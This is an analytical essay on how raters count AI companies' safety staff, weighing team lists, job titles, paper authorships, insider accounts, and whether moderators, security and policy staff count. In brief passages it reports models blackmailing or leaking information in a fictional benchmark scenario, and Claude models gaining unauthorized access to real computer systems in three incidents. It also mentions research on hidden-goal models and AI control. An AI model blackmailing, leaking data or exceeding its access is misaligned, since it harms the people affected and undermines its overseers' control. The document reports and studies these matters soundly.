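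Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives the safety team's size as a share of all staff, not as a headcount. The share is under 5% at Anthropic, under 3% at Google DeepMind and at OpenAI, under 2% at Meta and under 1% at xAI. These figures are upper limits, so they don't show whether DeepMind or OpenAI has the larger share, and they leave a wide range of possible headcounts at a large company. At a company with 50,000 employees, a share of under 2% could mean ten people or 900.

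The review also lists each company's safety teams, using a broader scope than its own definition of safety. Arb Research defines AI safety as technical work to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects, which excludes misuse and policy. But its list for Anthropic includes Safeguards and Trust and Safety, and its list for DeepMind includes a team whose work includes banning accounts. For OpenAI, it lists research teams and two oversight bodies, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Adding up the members of all these OpenAI groups would probably count some people twice, since advisory group members tend to have another job in the company.

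Team lists, like FLI's survey question, miss safety researchers who work in other teams. Arb Research describes safety at Meta as "integrated into" capabilities research, with a few people working on alignment elsewhere in the company, so a count based on Meta's team names would find very few safety staff. Similarly, when a company dissolves a safety team and moves its members to other departments, they disappear from the count even if they continue the same work.

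Arb Research counts people by line of research instead of by team, and does so for the field as a whole. It estimates, for example, that 10 to 50 FTEs work on unlearning. It also estimates that more than 500 "in some sense" work on the broad effort to improve models' behavior by adjusting their output, which post-training teams do at most companies. That one entry is nearly as large as the entire technical field in the other 2025 estimate, so how one counts post-training engineers could affect the total more than any error in counting the rest.

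Estimates by research topic are often very rough. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry in its review. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) listed one small research program at 1 to 10 FTEs, which a commenter narrowed to 2. Adding up many such ranges gives a total too wide to be much use. It also counts people more than once, because researchers move between topics. The 2025 review names the researcher Alex Cloud under both unlearning and inoculation prompting, a training technique meant to stop mild misbehavior from spreading, so the total counts Cloud twice unless the counter divides Cloud's time between the two topics.

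### Counting job titles

Outsiders can use LinkedIn to count staff who aren't listed on any team page. They search for a company's current employees, pick out titles and descriptions with words such as "safety", "alignment", "interpretability" or "red team", and read the profiles to remove false matches. For example, a safety manager may be responsible for electrical hazards at a company that runs data centers, or may investigate child abuse at a social network. The second job protects users, but perhaps none of the work concerns an AI model.

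Job titles may also not show who works on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whether they study deception in models or make models run faster. Some employees have no profile, and security staff have good reason to keep theirs vague. Former employees who forget to update their profiles stay in the count, and they may also be counted at a new employer if they appear on its team page. Contractors sometimes list the client as their employer instead of the agency.

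These errors can raise or lower the count, so they can cancel out. Suppose a search finds 90 safety staff at a company. Ten have left and 25 are moderators, so only 55 are technical safety researchers. The search also missed 45 researchers with generic titles, so the true narrow count is 100. The search result is off by 10%, but more than a third of the people in it aren't current technical safety researchers. If the company then hired 40 moderators, someone relying on the search could wrongly infer a large investment in technical safety research.

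In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson based an argument about the industry's priorities on a count of roles. She wrote that the people making sure AI is safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", and called her figures a rough estimate. Such flights carry roughly 150 to 400 passengers, so the comparison implies a few hundred people at most. She counted "safety-oriented roles", which could easily include product safety engineers or policy staff as well as researchers. If it does, a count of dedicated researchers alone would be smaller and her point stronger. If she counted only dedicated researchers, the companies could fairly reply that she left out most of the people who keep their products safe.

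Olson also described investment in these roles as a rounding error compared with the money spent on making AI more powerful. A headcount can support only part of that claim, because much of the cost of building a more powerful model is computing. A company's spending may therefore be more lopsided than its staffing. Comparing spending would also require knowing how much computing power the safety researchers get.

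### Counting authors

Research papers are a better source than job titles in one respect, because they show what people have worked on. To count authors, a researcher collects a company's papers from a set period, keeps those that meet a definition of safety research, and lists everyone who gives the company as an affiliation. The researcher then merges different spellings of the same name and decides how to treat people who appear only once. A paper's author list may include both someone who helped with the code for an afternoon and someone who spent a year on the project.

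*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) carried out the first part of this procedure. It sorted papers from leading AI companies by research area and reported each area's share of the papers, not the number of people who wrote them. The largest share shown, 39%, went to improving human feedback, which means finding better ways to train models on people's preferences when people struggle to judge the answers. The authors corrected the results in September 2024 because errors in their code had left out some relevant papers. A headcount based on an automatic search for papers runs the same risk, and one missing paper can leave several people out of the count.

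The count also depends heavily on the definition of safety research. The work behind the 39% belongs to scalable oversight, one of the topics in FLI's survey question, but the critic of AI Lab Watch warned that companies can easily present work on more capable models under that name. Excluding the whole area would remove well over a third of the papers and every author who had worked on nothing else, while including it might mean counting people whose main job is to make the company's models more useful.

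Shares of papers don't convert directly into shares of staff, because a short paper counts as much as a long one, as in FLI's publication count. Counting distinct authors removes much of this distortion, because it counts someone with eight papers only once.

Some authors don't work for the company. Arb Research lists *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* among OpenAI's safety output for 2025, but its first author worked at Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception. Many other papers include trainees and university partners. Checking affiliations removes most of these people, but not interns, who may list the company as their affiliation and leave before the paper comes out. Someone who works at both a university and a company could appear in both totals.

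Counting staff by authorship misses safety staff who don't publish, and may miss people whose work appears in other kinds of document. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work is now in its system cards, the roughly 60-page documents that accompany new models. Including system cards would add some of the people who test models before release, but could also add many who built the model and did no safety work.

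Author counts also lag behind changes in staff. If a company loses half its safety researchers in the spring, papers they finished earlier may keep appearing through the autumn, and a count of that year's authors might show no loss. New hires may work for a year before they publish anything, so author counts tend to understate the current team at a company that is hiring quickly.

### Asking former employees

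People who have worked inside a company know who did what, whatever their titles. The best-known insider count comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024. He told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. AGI safety is research on keeping such systems from causing a catastrophe.

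The headline's figure of nearly half comes from a loss of about 14 people out of 30, or 47%. Readers could check much of this count because the article named ten people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman and the two leaders of the Superalignment team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Kokotajlo thought people were giving up individually rather than leaving together. He could not speak for everyone's reasons, but suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it.

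Kokotajlo's numbers track one group of people and leave out any replacements, so his statement would still be true if OpenAI had recruited 20 more researchers that summer. He left in April, before several of the departures, so he had to rely on others for the later months, though he still had friends working on AGI safety at OpenAI.

Kokotajlo also had a narrow group in mind. Goldman pointed out that other people at OpenAI worked on the safety of its current models, and that some members of the dissolved Superalignment team had moved to teams where they could continue similar projects. It is unclear whether Kokotajlo counted governance researchers like himself. A former employee's memory is most reliable for a small group of close colleagues, and a former researcher at a company as large as OpenAI may have little idea how many engineers maintain its classifiers.

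Insiders who speak to reporters often have a grievance, and Kokotajlo was openly critical of OpenAI, which is a reason to check his numbers but not to dismiss them. OpenAI could have corrected them, but its spokesperson instead said the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and welcomed debate about risk. This doesn't prove Kokotajlo right, because companies often decline to discuss staffing, but OpenAI could easily have given a larger figure if it had one it was happy to publish.

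How much the departures matter depends on which risks one takes seriously. The prominent AI researchers Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun regarded concern about threats to humanity as overblown, so they probably would not judge OpenAI's safety by the number of its AGI safety researchers. But Goldman also noted that these safety researchers had devised some of the best ways to stop present models from writing malware or giving instructions for making bioweapons. If so, their departure could also weaken product safety, and a count of product safety staff alone would not show it.

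About a year after Kokotajlo's count, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) advised OpenAI to rebuild the capacity its safety team had lost. One of the institute's reviewers said then that OpenAI had lost "most" of its researchers in the area, which is more than "nearly half". More people may have left in the meantime, or the reviewer may have had a different group in mind. The independent estimate of 15 technical safety FTEs at OpenAI in 2025 is close to Kokotajlo's 16, but it only weakly confirms his figure, because his leaves out anyone hired after the departures began and the later one should include them.

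## Which researchers and engineers count as doing safety work?

Raters have to guess from papers and job titles what employees at a company like OpenAI work on. Even if they knew how every employee spent their time, they would still have to decide which researchers and engineers work on safety. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* states in a footnote that there is "no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research", where capabilities research is work that makes models able to do more.

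### What these staff do in a week

An alignment researcher might train a small model to pursue a hidden goal, then check whether a new training method removes the goal or only teaches the model to hide it better. The case for counting this person as safety staff is strong, because people working on the product are unlikely to investigate that question. But "alignment" can also mean getting a model to do what its users want, which makes it good at writing code. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes the objection that the field has slid into "business alignment", which reduces human values to customers' preferences about tasks such as summarizing and copy editing. The paper contrasts this objection with the older argument for alignment research, that a powerful system pursuing a slightly wrong goal may sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out.

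An interpretability researcher might find a pattern in a model's internal activity that seems to accompany deception, read the texts that activate it, then suppress it and see whether the model's answers change. This could expose a lie that the answers alone would not reveal. A critic could object to counting these researchers, arguing that much of the work is basic science, which may help people build stronger models as well as safer ones, and that any benefit may be years away. The delay is a poor reason to exclude them, since a headcount measures effort and research often takes years to produce benefits.

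A capability tester runs a model on each task many times and spends much of the week reading failed attempts to find out whether the model lacked the skill or the test software crashed. A company can't choose sensible safeguards without this information. But a test doesn't make a model safer unless somebody acts on the result, and a developer can use the same hacking or coding tasks to measure progress on a product. It would help a rater to know who receives the results, because a tester who reports to people who can delay a release has a better claim to count as safety staff than one whose scores are used in advertising.

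Post-training engineers collect examples of good answers, train the model on them, and compare the new version with the old one to see what has become worse. Many also use RLHF, which trains the model using people's ratings of its answers. Few staff have more influence over how a released model behaves, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* notes that researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique. But an engineer who uses it may spend most of the week on the model's tone, formatting or coding.

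Engineers who build safety classifiers gather recent jailbreaks, retrain the classifier to catch them, and check how many harmless requests it now blocks by mistake. Unlike most researchers, they stop real attempts at misuse. The usual objection to counting them as safety staff is that this is routine engineering for any company with a public chatbot. Whether they count also depends on what the classifier blocks, since an engineer might use the same method to block questions about nerve agents one month and requests for copyrighted song lyrics the next.

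### Three tests a rater could apply

Under a purpose test, a rater counts people whose work mainly aims to reduce harm from AI. Most readers would expect a safety headcount to mean something close to this. Its weakness is that outsiders can't observe aims, and a company has a strong incentive to describe them generously. An engineer and a manager may also disagree about what the same project is for.

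A subject test counts people as safety staff if they work on listed topics or methods, such as interpretability or RLHF, rather than by their aims. The examples in the Future of Life Institute's survey question encourage companies to count this way. Outsiders can check papers and job descriptions against the list, but the list goes out of date, and a company can rename a project to fit it.

A commercial test counts only work that the company would not fund for commercial reasons alone. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* is a starting point because it considers three incentives for each research area: the company's reputation, regulation, and whether the work makes products more useful. It identifies three areas where companies publish little and have weak incentives to do more. These are model organisms of misalignment, the risks of many AI systems interacting, and "safety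 by design", such as formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways. Together they account for 3 of the 80 papers it collected from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The commercial test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a company would have done without its other motives. Also, if a government made dangerous-capability tests compulsory, the people who run them would no longer count as safety staff, even though their work would be the same.

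The table gives a plausible verdict for each kind of work.

| Work | Purpose test | Subject test | Commercial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on hidden goals | Count | Count | Mostly count |
| Interpretability | Count if the aim is to find dangerous behavior | Count | Count in part, since rules on explainable AI may create demand |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Count if the results inform safety decisions | Count | Doubtful where law or reputation requires them |
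| RLHF and other post-training | Count in part | Depends on whether the list names RLHF | Mostly leave out |
| Safety classifiers | Count if they block serious harm | Depends on whether the list covers product safety | Mostly leave out |

### One engineer under all three tests

Post-training is the hardest work to classify. For example, an engineer might train a model both to refuse harmful requests and to follow instructions better. The engineer prepares 10,000 examples for a single training run. In 2,000 of them the model should refuse, and in the other 8,000 it should do exactly what the user asked.

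A fifth of the engineer's examples concern refusals, so a rater applying the purpose test might credit the engineer with a fifth of an FTE. But the engineer could truthfully attribute half the week to safety, because deciding where a legitimate question about a virus becomes a dangerous one may take much longer than writing an example about formatting. Some examples also make the model both safer and more useful, such as those that teach it to reliably obey an instruction never to reveal a customer's address. If the rater counts only people whose main aim is safety, the engineer is included only if the estimated share of safety work exceeds half.

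The result of the subject test depends on how the rater writes the list. If the list includes RLHF as a method, the engineer counts as one full person, and so does a colleague who uses RLHF only to improve the model's jokes. If it instead includes refusal training as a topic, the colleague doesn't count, and the rater again has to divide the engineer's time.

Under the commercial test, the engineer probably doesn't count as safety staff, because customers pay for a model that follows instructions and dislike one that insults them. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* also describes RLHF as reasonably effective at preventing offensive replies, which protects a company's reputation. Refusal work might still count if it goes beyond anything customers or journalists would notice, such as weeks spent getting the model to refuse help with a rare route to a biological weapon.

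The same engineer therefore counts as 0, 0.2 to 0.5, or 1 member of the safety staff. A team of 40 people with the same duties could count as 0, 8 to 20, or 40. Z.ai's figure of 20 to 30 included its post-training team, so it could be read in any of these ways.

### How far safety and capability overlap

If better models were automatically safer, there would be little point in counting many safety staff separately. Ren and colleagues tested part of this idea in 2024. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score by combining its results on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results.

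They then used Spearman correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations used to test alignment with human preferences, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so these two alignment benchmarks behaved much like additional capability benchmarks. The amount of computing used to train a model predicted the alignment results about as well as this score did.

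Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting work as safety research when it does not especially improve safety. A company could safetywash its headcount by including everyone whose work raises an alignment score, even though a bigger model would also have raised that score.

The choice of benchmarks limits what the result shows about the rest of the alignment staff. A model's high rank on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), the leaderboard the Future of Life Institute uses to choose which companies to rate, reveals little about whether the model has hidden goals. Ren and colleagues accept that if dangerous edge cases persist in more capable models, current alignment benchmarks fail to capture them. Their result is a good reason not to count people merely because their work has "alignment" in its name, but a weak reason to leave out the researcher who trains models with hidden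 goals, since these benchmarks wouldn't measure that researcher's success.

Later work suggests the overlap is less uniform. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of agents' actions and decide which were unsafe. Models' accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was only 0.16 for the share of safe records that models correctly judged safe. The choice of scoring method can therefore change whether a benchmark looks like a test of capability.

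In another of their tests, a model in a fictional scenario had the chance to blackmail someone or leak information. Models with more knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of -0.44 between knowledge and restraint across 21 models. The study was exploratory, but in this case general progress did not make models safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives a simpler reason why progress may make safety harder. GPT-5 could produce harmful weapon designs that the much older GPT-2 could not, so people may judge the newer model less safe. A team that stays the same size may then have more to do with each release.

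There is also some evidence that direct safety work has an effect of its own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behavior reduced vulnerability substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. That supports counting at least part of a post-training team as safety staff, but the team's label still needs checking. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, found that benchmarks sharing a capability label usually ranked models similarly, while those sharing the label "refusal" or "bias" often did not. So if a company reports that 30 people work on refusals, it is still unclear what they are improving. The study does not treat the disagreement as proof that the benchmarks are bad, since one safety label may cover several properties.

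A rater who excluded all work that also improves the product would leave out much useful safety work. Car makers have commercial reasons to fit good brakes, but brake engineers still work on safety. Similarly, if researchers found an easy way to make models honest, customers would want it at once, and it would make no sense to remove those researchers from the headcount because they had succeeded.

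This reply is convincing if the headcount is meant to measure how much effort goes into making models safer. It is less convincing if the headcount is meant to show what a company gives up for safety, which is one of the main reasons raters want the number, because a company gives up little by paying for work its customers would have demanded anyway. The purpose test therefore suits raters who want to measure effort. The commercial test is the hardest of the three to apply, but it is better suited to measuring what a company sacrifices.

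### Safety work outside safety teams

The tests so far concern what a person does, but companies usually report staff by team. As a result, the Future of Life Institute's survey misses safety researchers who belong to other teams. For example, when OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, it had staff dedicated to AI safety in various other teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*.

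Companies have a reasonable case for spreading safety staff across teams. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became VP of Research and Safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo from Mark Chen, the chief research officer, telling staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics answer that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) describes similar reorganizations at Google and Meta and reports critics' view that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions.

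A rater who counts only dedicated teams takes the critics' side in this argument, perhaps without meaning to. Counting individuals by their work avoids that, but it is easy to abuse. If a company claimed that each of its 500 researchers spent 5% of their time on safety, it could report 25 full-time equivalents without employing any safety specialists, and no outsider could check the claim.

Safety teams also include people who do no research. OpenAI has advertised for a research program manager in alignment, whose duties include turning vague goals into plans, tracking projects and running fellowships. The Future of Life Institute's question excludes this manager, even though alignment researchers' hours would count if they did the planning themselves. The purpose test would include the manager, though the effect on any total is small.

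### When a safety team disappears

A reorganization can reduce the number of people in safety teams by more than it reduces safety work. Suppose a company dissolves a safety team of 25. Five people leave, eight join other safety teams, and twelve join product teams, where they spend half their time on the same research. The number of people in safety teams falls by 17, but the work falls by 11 full-time equivalents (FTEs), from 25 to 14. A critic who says the team's work has ended overstates the loss, and a company that says only that the work continues omits that it has shrunk by almost half.

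To work this out for a real team, a rater needs to know where its members went, which is only partly known for Superalignment. Both its leaders left OpenAI, and other members had left in the preceding months. OpenAI said its research teams would absorb the work. It made John Schulman the scientific lead for alignment, but he had also left by the end of August. These accounts don't show how many members stayed or what share of their time they still spent on safety.

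A staff count also includes researchers in full even if they don't have the computing power to run their experiments. OpenAI promised the team 20% of its computing power in 2023, but Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, later complained that the company had not invested enough of it in the problem.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams, but did not name those teams. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and announced in July 2026 that he would leave at the end of that month.

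Accounts of what happened to the team's work seem to conflict. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* reports that Achiam described the research as "wrapping up". OpenAI says the staff still do similar alignment work, according to 吕 (2026) in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Both could be true if the old projects ended and the same people began related ones, but outsiders can't tell without knowing the staff's new assignments.

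It is also doubtful that a narrow count should have included this team. Platformer describes the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, but The Next Web calls it the successor to Superalignment, which makes it sound like a technical research group. "Mission alignment" most naturally means keeping the company true to its mission, which is a different problem from getting a model to pursue the right goals. A rater who searched for teams with "alignment" in their names would have recorded a loss of seven safety staff, but anywhere from none to all seven may have been technical safety researchers.

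The latest dispute is over whether OpenAI has disbanded its Preparedness group, which assesses catastrophic risks. OpenAI listed the group in its answer to the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 survey, but the Financial Times then reported that the company had disbanded it at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, telling the technology news site The Next Web that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) notes that no one disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate risks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job over the change.

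A count of teams would therefore fall by one under the newspaper's account but stay the same under OpenAI's. A count of people might not change under either account. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now studies the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. The Future of Life Institute does not include that topic in its examples of safety research, but a company could reasonably report it as risk modeling.

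## Do moderators, security staff, policy staff and contractors count?

Most of the people who keep a large technology company's users safe are not researchers. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) puts the company's "safety and security" team at around 40,000 people. For the same year, one independent researcher estimated that the whole technical AI safety field had about 600 FTEs. If a rater counted Meta's entire team, the company's AI safety researchers would hardly affect the total.

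### Moderators on social networks

Moderators at Facebook review posts that users have reported, or that software has picked out because they seem severe or are spreading fast. They decide whether each post breaks a rule and, if so, label which one. The posts removed as a result include terrorist propaganda, threats and images of child abuse. The labels also help train the software that removes similar posts automatically.

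Some moderator headcounts are public because the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large online platforms to report the staff who moderate content for their EU service, broken down by official language (Article 42, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The table combines figures from Meta's report and Google's *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) with a newer figure for Meta from the trade publication Social Media Today.

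| Company | Date | Group | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | August 2025 | Whole "safety and security" team | About 40,000 |
| Meta | August 2025 | Reviewers of content that needs no language skills, worldwide | About 4,600 |
| Meta | August 2025 | Reviewers for the EU's official languages | 7,932, adding up the languages |
| Meta | First half of 2026 | EU moderators | About 5,900 |
| Google | June 2025 | YouTube moderation, worldwide | Over 8,600 FTEs |

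Adding up figures for separate languages can mislead. Google counts a YouTube moderator under every EU language in which they reviewed at least ten videos during the half-year. YouTube's rows add up to 12,553, nearly 50% more than the FTE figure. The English row also includes engineers and product managers who support moderation. At Meta, about two-thirds of the 7,932 reviewers work in Spanish or Portuguese. Meta says its teams for those languages cover the whole world, so some of these reviewers may spend much of their time on posts from Latin America.

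Neither company's report gives the number of moderators for its AI products. Meta's language figures cover Facebook and Instagram. Google's report covers Search, Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube, but not its Gemini chatbot.

There is a strong case for leaving social network moderators out of an AI developer's safety headcount. Facebook would need them even if Meta had never trained a chatbot, and some of their work has little to do with AI safety. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed, without automation, about a million Marketplace listings in the EU for breaking its rules on services.

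The number of moderators also depends on how much people post and how much of the review work software can do. Automation accounted for 81% of the unpaid content, such as ordinary posts, that Facebook removed in the EU in that period. According to Social Media Today, Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report, a fall of 23%. The publication suggests the fall could be part of Meta's wider move toward AI tools. A rater who counted moderators would record a loss of about 1,800 safety staff, three times the estimated size of the world's technical safety field, even if Meta had changed nothing about how it makes its AI models safe.

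The case for counting moderators is stronger when a social network contains an AI product. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* describes an inquiry into whether the social network X properly assessed the risks of building in Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Commission's concerns include manipulated sexual images, some of which may amount to child sexual abuse material. An X moderator who removes an image that Grok produced is limiting the harm from an AI model, just as a moderator at an AI company would. It would be reasonable to count the time spent on this work, but it is hard to measure because a moderator often can't tell which tool made an image.

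OpenAI could probably comply with the DSA without revealing how many people moderate ChatGPT. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, so OpenAI must meet the act's strictest requirements by January 2027. But Article 42 requires moderation staff numbers only from platforms, a separate category from search engines. Google's staff table, for example, has columns for Maps, Play, Shopping and YouTube but none for Search.

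### Staff who police an AI product

Raters have more reason to count people who deal with misuse of an AI model, but these people often work in mixed teams. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says the company's Safeguards team has experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. It doesn't give the size of the team or of any specialism.

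Before a model is released, the team writes the rules for using Claude, advises the people who train the model, and tests whether Claude follows the rules. After release, it runs classifiers that look for violations as conversations happen. It can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply, or warn the user and close the account.

Some of the team's work needs investigators as well as software. An influence campaign may consist of hundreds of messages that each look innocent, so the team summarizes individual exchanges and examines an account's summaries together. Its threat intelligence staff also watch hacker forums and other places where people discuss how to misuse models.

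The best argument for counting these staff is that they prevent harm from AI products. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, tests showed that it could help people create and spread spam. By the launch, Anthropic had built new ways to detect this and an option to turn the tool off for suspicious accounts. A researcher studying future models would probably not have caught the problem.

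The team also works on much more serious risks than spam. *Building safeguards for Claude* describes tests of how much the model could help someone with cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A recruitment post, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, says the team builds classifiers and probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) that run on every conversation with Claude Opus. A safety headcount that excluded these engineers would leave out people who build some of the main protections against a catastrophe.

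The case against counting the whole team is that some of its work mainly protects the company. Anthropic advertised for an analyst to manage payment fraud and disputes "to protect revenue" and keep the company in good standing with payment partners, which is work that online retailers need too. Other enforcement work does protect the public, but the number of staff it needs depends partly on the number of customers, so a company could double its moderators without giving each user more protection.

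Anthropic draws some distinction between this work and research. Its *Voluntary commitments* lists policy tests by the Safeguards team separately from research on emerging risks, for which it points to the blogs of the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Science team. But a rater can't count or exclude the whole Safeguards team, because it includes both the engineer who builds a classifier for biological weapons and the analyst who works on payment fraud. Under the purpose test, which counts people whose work mainly aims to reduce harm from AI, the engineer clearly qualifies and the analyst probably doesn't.

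An analyst who closes the accounts of people who use Claude to write scam messages is harder to classify. A Facebook moderator who removes scams does similar work and protects the same kind of victim. A rater can still reasonably count the analyst but not the moderator, because an AI lab rating concerns the harm that a company's AI does or enables. The same reasoning would also justify counting a Facebook moderator who works full-time on misuse of Meta's chatbot.

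### Security staff

Besides controlling access to a model's weights, security staff watch for large transfers of data, fix weaknesses in the company's software and investigate employees who behave suspiciously. Security staff at a bank do most of the same work.

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it on their own computers, where no company classifier would check the requests and no moderator could close the account. They could also retrain the model so that it stopped refusing harmful requests. A single theft could undo months of work by post-training engineers, safeguards engineers and enforcement staff. If those people count as safety staff because they keep the model from helping someone make a biological weapon, the security staff who prevent its theft have a strong claim too.

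The objection to counting security staff is that a company would protect its weights even if it cared nothing about safety, because they are expensive to produce and competitors want them. Many of its security staff also protect payroll records, customers' data and office laptops. Customers would value this work, but it has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. A developer that handled a lot of medical data might need a large security department even if its models were too weak to help a terrorist.

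It therefore makes sense to count security staff by what they protect. Someone who works full time on controlling access to the model weights helps prevent a danger specific to AI, whatever the company's motive for paying them. The case for counting someone who filters phishing emails is much weaker, although a successful phishing email could be the first step in stealing the weights. This overlap makes it hard to determine exactly what share of security staff to count, and a company that wanted a high number could say that most of its security department protects the weights.

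The same job can also matter more at one developer than another. DeepSeek, Z.ai and some other companies let anyone download the weights of many of their models. Protecting those weights gives a company time to finish its tests before release, but it prevents almost no misuse afterward. A rater who counted weight security the same way everywhere would give these companies too much credit for protecting weights they plan to release.

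Security staff have an especially good claim to count as safety staff when they guard against the model itself. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents, and about a month later it described changes to its alignment and security work. An engineer who limits what a model can reach, or checks the logs for unauthorized actions, uses ordinary security skills to deal with an AI risk. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute already counts research on AI control, in which researchers design safeguards against the model itself. It would be odd to count those researchers but not the security engineers who keep the safeguards running.

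Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections its models need as they become more capable. The October 2024 version said the company expected its stricter security standard, ASL-3, to require roughly 5–10% of employees to work on security and closely related matters. At a company with 2,000 employees, that would be 100 to 200 people.

Arb Research put Anthropic's safety team at under 5% of its staff in 2025, so counting everyone in security as safety staff could more than double the company's safety headcount. But the policy's figure was an expectation rather than a count of actual staff. The category could also include people who spend little time securing model weights, so anyone using it to estimate how many people do that work would have to guess how many of the 100 to 200 to exclude.

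Other companies' labels are even less informative. Meta's figure of 40,000 combines safety and security, and in its reply to the Future of Life Institute, Meta named an AI Security Team but did not give its size. A small developer that rents its computers from a cloud company also depends on that company's security staff, who would be on the developer's payroll only if it built its own data centers.

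### Policy staff

Some people with "policy" in their job title write the rules for using a model. At Anthropic, the Safeguards team writes the Usage Policy, which covers topics such as child safety, elections and cybersecurity, and gives more detailed guidance for healthcare and finance. When considering a rule, the team looks at how likely a misuse is, how large it could be, and whether it could cause physical, psychological, economic or social harm or restrict people's autonomy.

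The team then has outside specialists test the rules by giving Claude difficult prompts. During the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, to find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that sent people with election questions to sources such as TurboVote. The policy work led directly to a product change, which is a good reason to count the people who did it as safety staff.

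Staff who write rules may also enforce them. Anthropic advertised for a policy analyst on fraud and scams to turn their knowledge of fraud into policy and to design and carry out enforcement. A rater who counted moderators but not policy staff would have to count only part of this analyst's work. It is simpler to treat rule writing and enforcement as one job when the same person does both.

Other policy staff write a company's risk framework. They might specify that a model needs stronger protection once it can substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and set out who checks whether it has reached that point. The argument for counting them is that a worrying test result may have no consequence unless somebody has decided beforehand what should follow. Without such a framework, researchers who find a danger two days before a launch could have to argue about it with people already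 committed to the launch.

The argument against counting staff who draft a safety framework is that the framework prevents harm only if the company follows it. The same staff may draft a strict rule one year and a weaker replacement the next, and the headcount could be the same in both years. This is a reason to judge the framework separately, as SaferAI does, but the argument also applies to other safety staff, since a company can ignore its capability testers too.

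Lobbyists are harder to include. The best case for counting them is that a law can bind every developer, whereas an engineer usually improves only one developer's models. A lobbyist who helped pass a sensible requirement for outside testing might prevent more harm than a large team of engineers.

Lobbyists represent their employer, and a company might hire ten of them to fight a safety law. If a rater counted them as safety staff, the company's safety headcount would rise as a result. Counting only lobbyists who support good laws would make the total depend on which bills the rater likes. A company can also support one bill and oppose another in the same month, often through the same lobbyist.

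The Future of Life Institute avoids this problem by treating a company's position on regulation as separate evidence in its Information Sharing domain. That seems better than including lobbyists in the headcount, because readers can see which laws the company supported. Doing both would give the company credit twice for some of its lobbying.

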